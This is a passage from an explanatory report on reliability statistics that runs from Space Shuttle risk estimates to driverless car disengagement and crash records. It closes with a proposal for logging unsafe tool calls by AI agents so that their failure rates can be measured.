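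| New technology, significant time pressure, cost as important as safety | About 4 | Space Shuttle |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Up to 9 | Molniya and Soyuz |

A rough margin is better than none, but the multiples come from a handful of programmes, and the researchers judged each programme's time pressure and management after seeing how it turned out. An agency choosing its own row also has an incentive to describe itself as putting safety first.

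Another problem is that the margin is a multiple of the known risk, so if engineers halve a known risk, the margin halves too, as if they had also halved the risks they don't know about. Benjamin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for improvements with broad effects, such as the inspections in orbit after Columbia, which protected crews from both foam damage and space debris. They accept that it would be wrong for a narrow fix, such as a stronger version of one valve. Multiplying every known risk by five also leaves the risks in the same order, so the margin can help an agency decide whether to fly, but not what to fix.

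### What hindsight cannot prove

The 1 in 10 risk before Challenger is a model's estimate, and the flight record cannot confirm it. The chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights was 20 per cent whether the risk per flight was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, as the working engineers thought. The record therefore does not favour either figure, but it is strong evidence against the managers' 1 in 100,000, which would make a loss in 25 flights a 1 in 4,000 event.

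The programme lost fewer crews than the hindsight estimates imply. If the risk per flight was about 1 in 10 for the first 25 flights and at least 1 in 90 for the other 110, the expected number of losses was at least 3.6, but NASA lost two crews. With an expected number of 3.6, the chance of losing two or fewer was about 30 per cent, and a higher expected number would make that chance smaller. The crews may have been lucky, or the estimates may be somewhat too high.

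Hamlin and colleagues compared their 2009 estimate of 1 in 85 with the record to that point, two losses in 129 flights or about 1 in 65, and found good agreement. But the record covers every version of the Shuttle since 1981, while the estimate is for the improved 2009 version. If the risk had fallen as much as the hindsight study found, the two numbers should have been further apart.

Like any list of scenarios, the hindsight model may also be incomplete. If it omits a serious flaw that by chance never caused an accident, the early estimates are too low.

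A recalculation from 2011 also does not show what managers could have known in 1985. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told *Florida Today* that there was "no way to know at the time". This is fair for the figure of 1 in 10, but not for the general level of danger, since the 1983 estimate, the working engineers and the eroded rings all pointed to a risk far above 1 in 100,000. Before flights resumed in 1988, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* warned against the opposite mistake, calling the belief that Challenger had "no chance" as unrealistic as the earlier belief that each flight was a sure thing.

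### Fewer failures, almost the same risk

Duane's curve counts failures, and a falling count can hide a nearly constant risk. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 minor faults a year that cost $1,000 each, and a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 million. Engineers can either fix 90 per cent of the minor faults or halve the chance of the accident:

| | Before | Fix 90% of minor faults | Halve the chance of the accident |
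|---|---|---|---|
| Minor faults a year | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accidents a year, on average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss a year | $11 million | $10.1 million | $6 million |
| Fall in the number of failures | – | 90% | 0.005% |
| Fall in risk | – | 8% | 45% |

Fixing the minor faults would produce an excellent growth curve without making the accident less likely. Halving the chance of the accident would not visibly change the curve. Engineers using an importance measure based on expected loss would work on preventing the accident first.

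The Shuttle's flight software had a similar mixture of faults. Testers recorded 2,764 errors before the first flight. Orr, who worked on the software, later found that about 1 in 50 of the errors affecting launch and re-entry could have killed a crew. That rate suggests roughly 55 such errors among the 2,764. Even these were dangerous only in particular circumstances. One error could freeze all four main computers, but only if the last two working engines failed about a second apart.

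When Challenger was lost, the Shuttle's software contained more than 300 errors that engineers would discover over the next 25 years. Before flights resumed in 1988, they searched for errors similar to the dangerous ones they had already found, and discovered several more that had gone undetected on earlier flights. After that, according to Orr, nobody found another life-threatening error in software that had already flown. NASA's estimate of the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during launch was 1 in 600 for the first flight, which already allowed for crews escaping in ejection seats, and fell to 1 in 4,400 by the 133rd.

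Engineers can use a separate growth curve for each level of severity, so that minor faults don't hide severe ones. The Shuttle's curve for fatal accidents would have had only two points in 30 years, too few to show a trend. For the most severe failures, engineers therefore need to track warning signs such as eroded seals, or recalculate the risk from a model whenever the design changes.

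## Driverless cars and their failure records

Driverless cars cover millions of miles a week and often fail in small ways. Unlike the records from the Shuttle's few flights, their failure records can show whether failures are becoming rarer, as long as someone also records the miles driven.

### Disengagements in California, 2017 to 2019

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements. As *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) explains, a test car disengages from self-driving mode when the software or the human driver judges that it isn't safe to continue. Researchers often study disengagements instead of crashes because responsibility for a crash can be hard to establish, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

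Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. These historical data about test cars are of little use for judging the cars of 2026, but they show how the method works. The table adds approximate mileages and 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
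|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo reported the most disengagements and Pony AI the fewest, but Waymo drove about 14 times as far as Pony AI. Per mile, Waymo had the lowest rate of the four companies. These rates are still not a safety ranking, because some roads expose a car to more hazards per mile than others. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where a car meets more cyclists and double-parked vans per mile than on a quiet suburban road.

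To find the trend, Pan and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each company:

expected disengagements in month t = e^(α + βt) × x

Here x is the miles the company drove that month, α sets the starting rate per mile, and β sets how fast the rate changes. Each month's rate is e^β times the previous month's, so a negative β means reliability growth. For Cruise, β was −0.072, so e^β was 0.93 and the rate fell by 7 per cent a month, or about 58 per cent a year. Unlike the Duane and Crow-AMSAA models, this one uses calendar months for the trend and miles only for the exposure.

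### Correcting for clusters

The initial model uses a Poisson distribution for disengagements, in which events happen independently and the variance of the count equals its average. Real disengagements may cluster, for example when a faulty software release or a week of heavy rain causes many at once. The monthly counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, and an analyst who ignores this will be too confident about the trend.

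Suppose the fitted curve gives 10 disengagements in each of four months, but the log shows 14, 6, 6 and 14. Each count differs from the curve by 4. The analyst squares each difference, divides it by the expected 10 and adds up the results to get 6.4. Dividing this by 2 (four months minus the two constants in the curve) gives a dispersion factor, φ, of 3.2. If the events were independent, φ would be about 1. The analyst then multiplies the standard error of β by the square root of φ, here about 1.8.

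For Waymo, φ was 2.03, which raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. Before this correction, the 95 per cent interval for β ran from −0.043 to almost zero. Afterwards it ran from −0.052 to +0.010, which over a year means anything from a fall of nearly half in the disengagement rate to a rise of 13 per cent. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend that Waymo's engineers keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Pony AI's disengagements were even more clustered, with a φ of 2.99, but its rate fell so steeply that the whole interval stayed below zero. Cruise's disengagements showed little clustering, and its rate clearly fell.

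Waymo may still have been improving. It had joined California's programme in 2015 and already had the lowest failure rate, and under Duane's pattern, the longer a system has run, the longer it takes to halve that rate. The correction doesn't explain why the events cluster. Pan and colleagues suggest that changes in the fleet and in the mix of routes may be causes, and warn that monthly totals hide differences between individual cars.

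### Fewer disengagements and more risk

A disengagement usually causes no harm because a person takes over. The disengagement rate can also fall without the car becoming safer. A safety driver who has grown used to the car may intervene less often, and if the car then does something dangerous and the driver doesn't take over, no disengagement is recorded.

A company could also program its cars to hand over control less readily. Suppose this cuts disengagements from 120 to 24 per million miles, so the software handles 96 situations that a person used to handle. If 1 in 1,000 of those ends in a crash that costs $1 million, the disengagement rate falls by 80 per cent but the expected loss rises by $96,000 per million miles. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against combining disengagements with collisions unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity.

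Cruise's later history shows that a good disengagement trend can reveal little about severe failures. By October 2023, Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco without safety drivers. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is normally a sensible response to a collision, but it was dangerous with a person under the car.

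California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting its safety record. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars across the United States. Its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi programme in December 2024. Nobody could have predicted this accident from the 2017–2019 disengagements, because those came from cars with a person inside who could have stopped such a manoeuvre.

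### The rule of three

For the most severe failures, a company may have a record with no events at all. An analyst can still calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

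(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a system that has completed 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 100. An AI agent that has completed 78 airline tasks without a failure could still fail about 1 time in 26.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a single death. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes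 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show how safe driverless cars are before they went on sale. A robotaxi company can accumulate the necessary miles while carrying passengers, but the public bears the risk during the test.

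### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers have in the same parts of the same cities. Its figures work out to about 180 such crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance, and three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58. Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but even the top of the 95 per cent interval, about nine, would be 85 per cent below the human figure.

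Waymo's totals don't show whether its cars are improving, because they combine results from every software version. But an older worked example on the same page gives 34 airbag-deployment crashes in 71.1 million miles. The latest figures imply a total of about 80, so about 46 happened in the next 200 million miles. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, with a 95 per cent interval for the fall of roughly 25 to 69 per cent. This is good evidence that the cars became more reliable, if Waymo counted crashes the same way throughout and the crashes were not heavily clustered.

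Three cities had no serious-injury crashes, so the rule of three applies to them:

| City | Miles | Serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's record is clearly better than the human one in Los Angeles and, at this level of confidence, slightly better in Austin. In Atlanta, the clean record is weak evidence, since human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of matching it. Combining the three cities would lower the bound further, but the result would be misleading because it would leave out Phoenix and San Francisco, where the three serious crashes happened.

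Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and anything from none to six would be unsurprising. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figures but doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant comparison. The rule of three can't be used for deaths because it applies only when none have occurred. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the company's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, for its own cars and for human drivers.

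### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

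*Rise of the machines* had to account for differences in reporting before comparing driverless cars with human drivers. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The study therefore reviewed 736 crash reports from Waymo and other companies and kept only the 22 per cent that a person would probably have reported to the police. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

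The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo found. Airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and Waymo found the same reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

IIHS also found 50 police-reportable crashes that involved Cruise cars, but could not calculate a crash rate because US companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Without the mileage, people outside Cruise can't tell from these reports whether its cars crashed more or less often than human drivers do.

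### Closed freeway lanes

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's recent problems on freeways therefore don't affect its 82 per cent figure.

In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, attributes the fault to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began updating their software in June.

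The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The next day, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, its only fix was still to keep them off freeways.

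Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision per incident could still be as high as about 27 per cent, or 24 per cent by exact calculation. The uncertainty is greater than this because three of the incidents happened on one day and are not independent trials. Waymo's safety page doesn't list freeway mileage separately, so outsiders can't tell whether the June update reduced the rate of incidents per mile. California had good reason to act without that figure, because a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people and similar incidents had continued after the repair.

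### One fault in 3,067 cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so one fault can appear throughout the fleet, like any other common-cause failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that affected all 3,067 cars. The cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. Together, the feature and the new prediction method sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on, although the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Neither caused the fault alone, much like the trading rules in the Flash Crash.

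Shared software also speeds up repairs. Waymo installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November 2025, and nobody could correct a bad habit in 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But a fix that doesn't fully work leaves every car with the remaining fault. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair.

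Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced their rate. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, only about two months before it finished the repair, so there was more time for incidents afterwards. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most came after the repair, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. The incident count and the number of encounters with school buses would show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA has not made the count public. Even a large fall might not satisfy the regulator, because illegally passing a stopped school bus can kill a child. Waymo says it has had no citations for this since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but that could also be due to less enforcement.

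Shared faults also complicate the statistics. The seven cars that entered the same lane closure on 18 May provide little more evidence about how often the software fails than one car would. If all failures came in groups of seven, φ would be 7 and the margins of error would be about 2.6 times as wide as under the Poisson model.

A new software release also weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Earlier miles are still useful if most of the software is unchanged, but an analyst has to justify including them and cannot simply add the miles together.

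### Records for AI agents

Pan and colleagues argue that engineers could use the same methods for AI agents if companies kept suitable logs. The logs would record unsafe tool calls or uses of outdated memory instead of disengagements, and tool calls or hours of work instead of miles. They found no public collection of field data with this information.

A useful log would need at least these entries:

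| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| All tool calls or task-hours, including those without incident | To turn a count into a rate |
| Each failure, under a definition fixed in advance, with its severity | To keep mild and severe failures apart |
| Versions of the model, prompts, tools, memory and permissions | To compare failure rates before and after a change |
| The agents, sources and handoffs involved | To find failures with a shared cause |
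| Human checks and interventions | To tell safer behaviour from less careful supervision |
| Repairs and recovery | To see whether a fix worked and how long the harm lasted |

Suppose version 1 of an agent makes 30 unsafe tool calls out of 200,000, and version 2 makes 36 out of 600,000. The count has risen by 20 per cent, but the rate has fallen by 60 per cent, from 0.15 to 0.06 per 1,000 calls. If the failures are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the fall is about 35 to 75 per cent. If they are clustered with a φ of 4, the interval is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale and runs from a fall of 85 per cent to a rise of 5 per cent, so the company could not be confident that version 2 is safer. Without the entries on shared sources and handoffs, the company might never learn that most of the 36 unsafe calls came from one corrupted document.

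If version 2 has never deleted a customer's database in its 600,000 calls, and the calls are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that it does so at most once in 200,000 calls. At a million calls a day, that could still mean five deleted databases a day.
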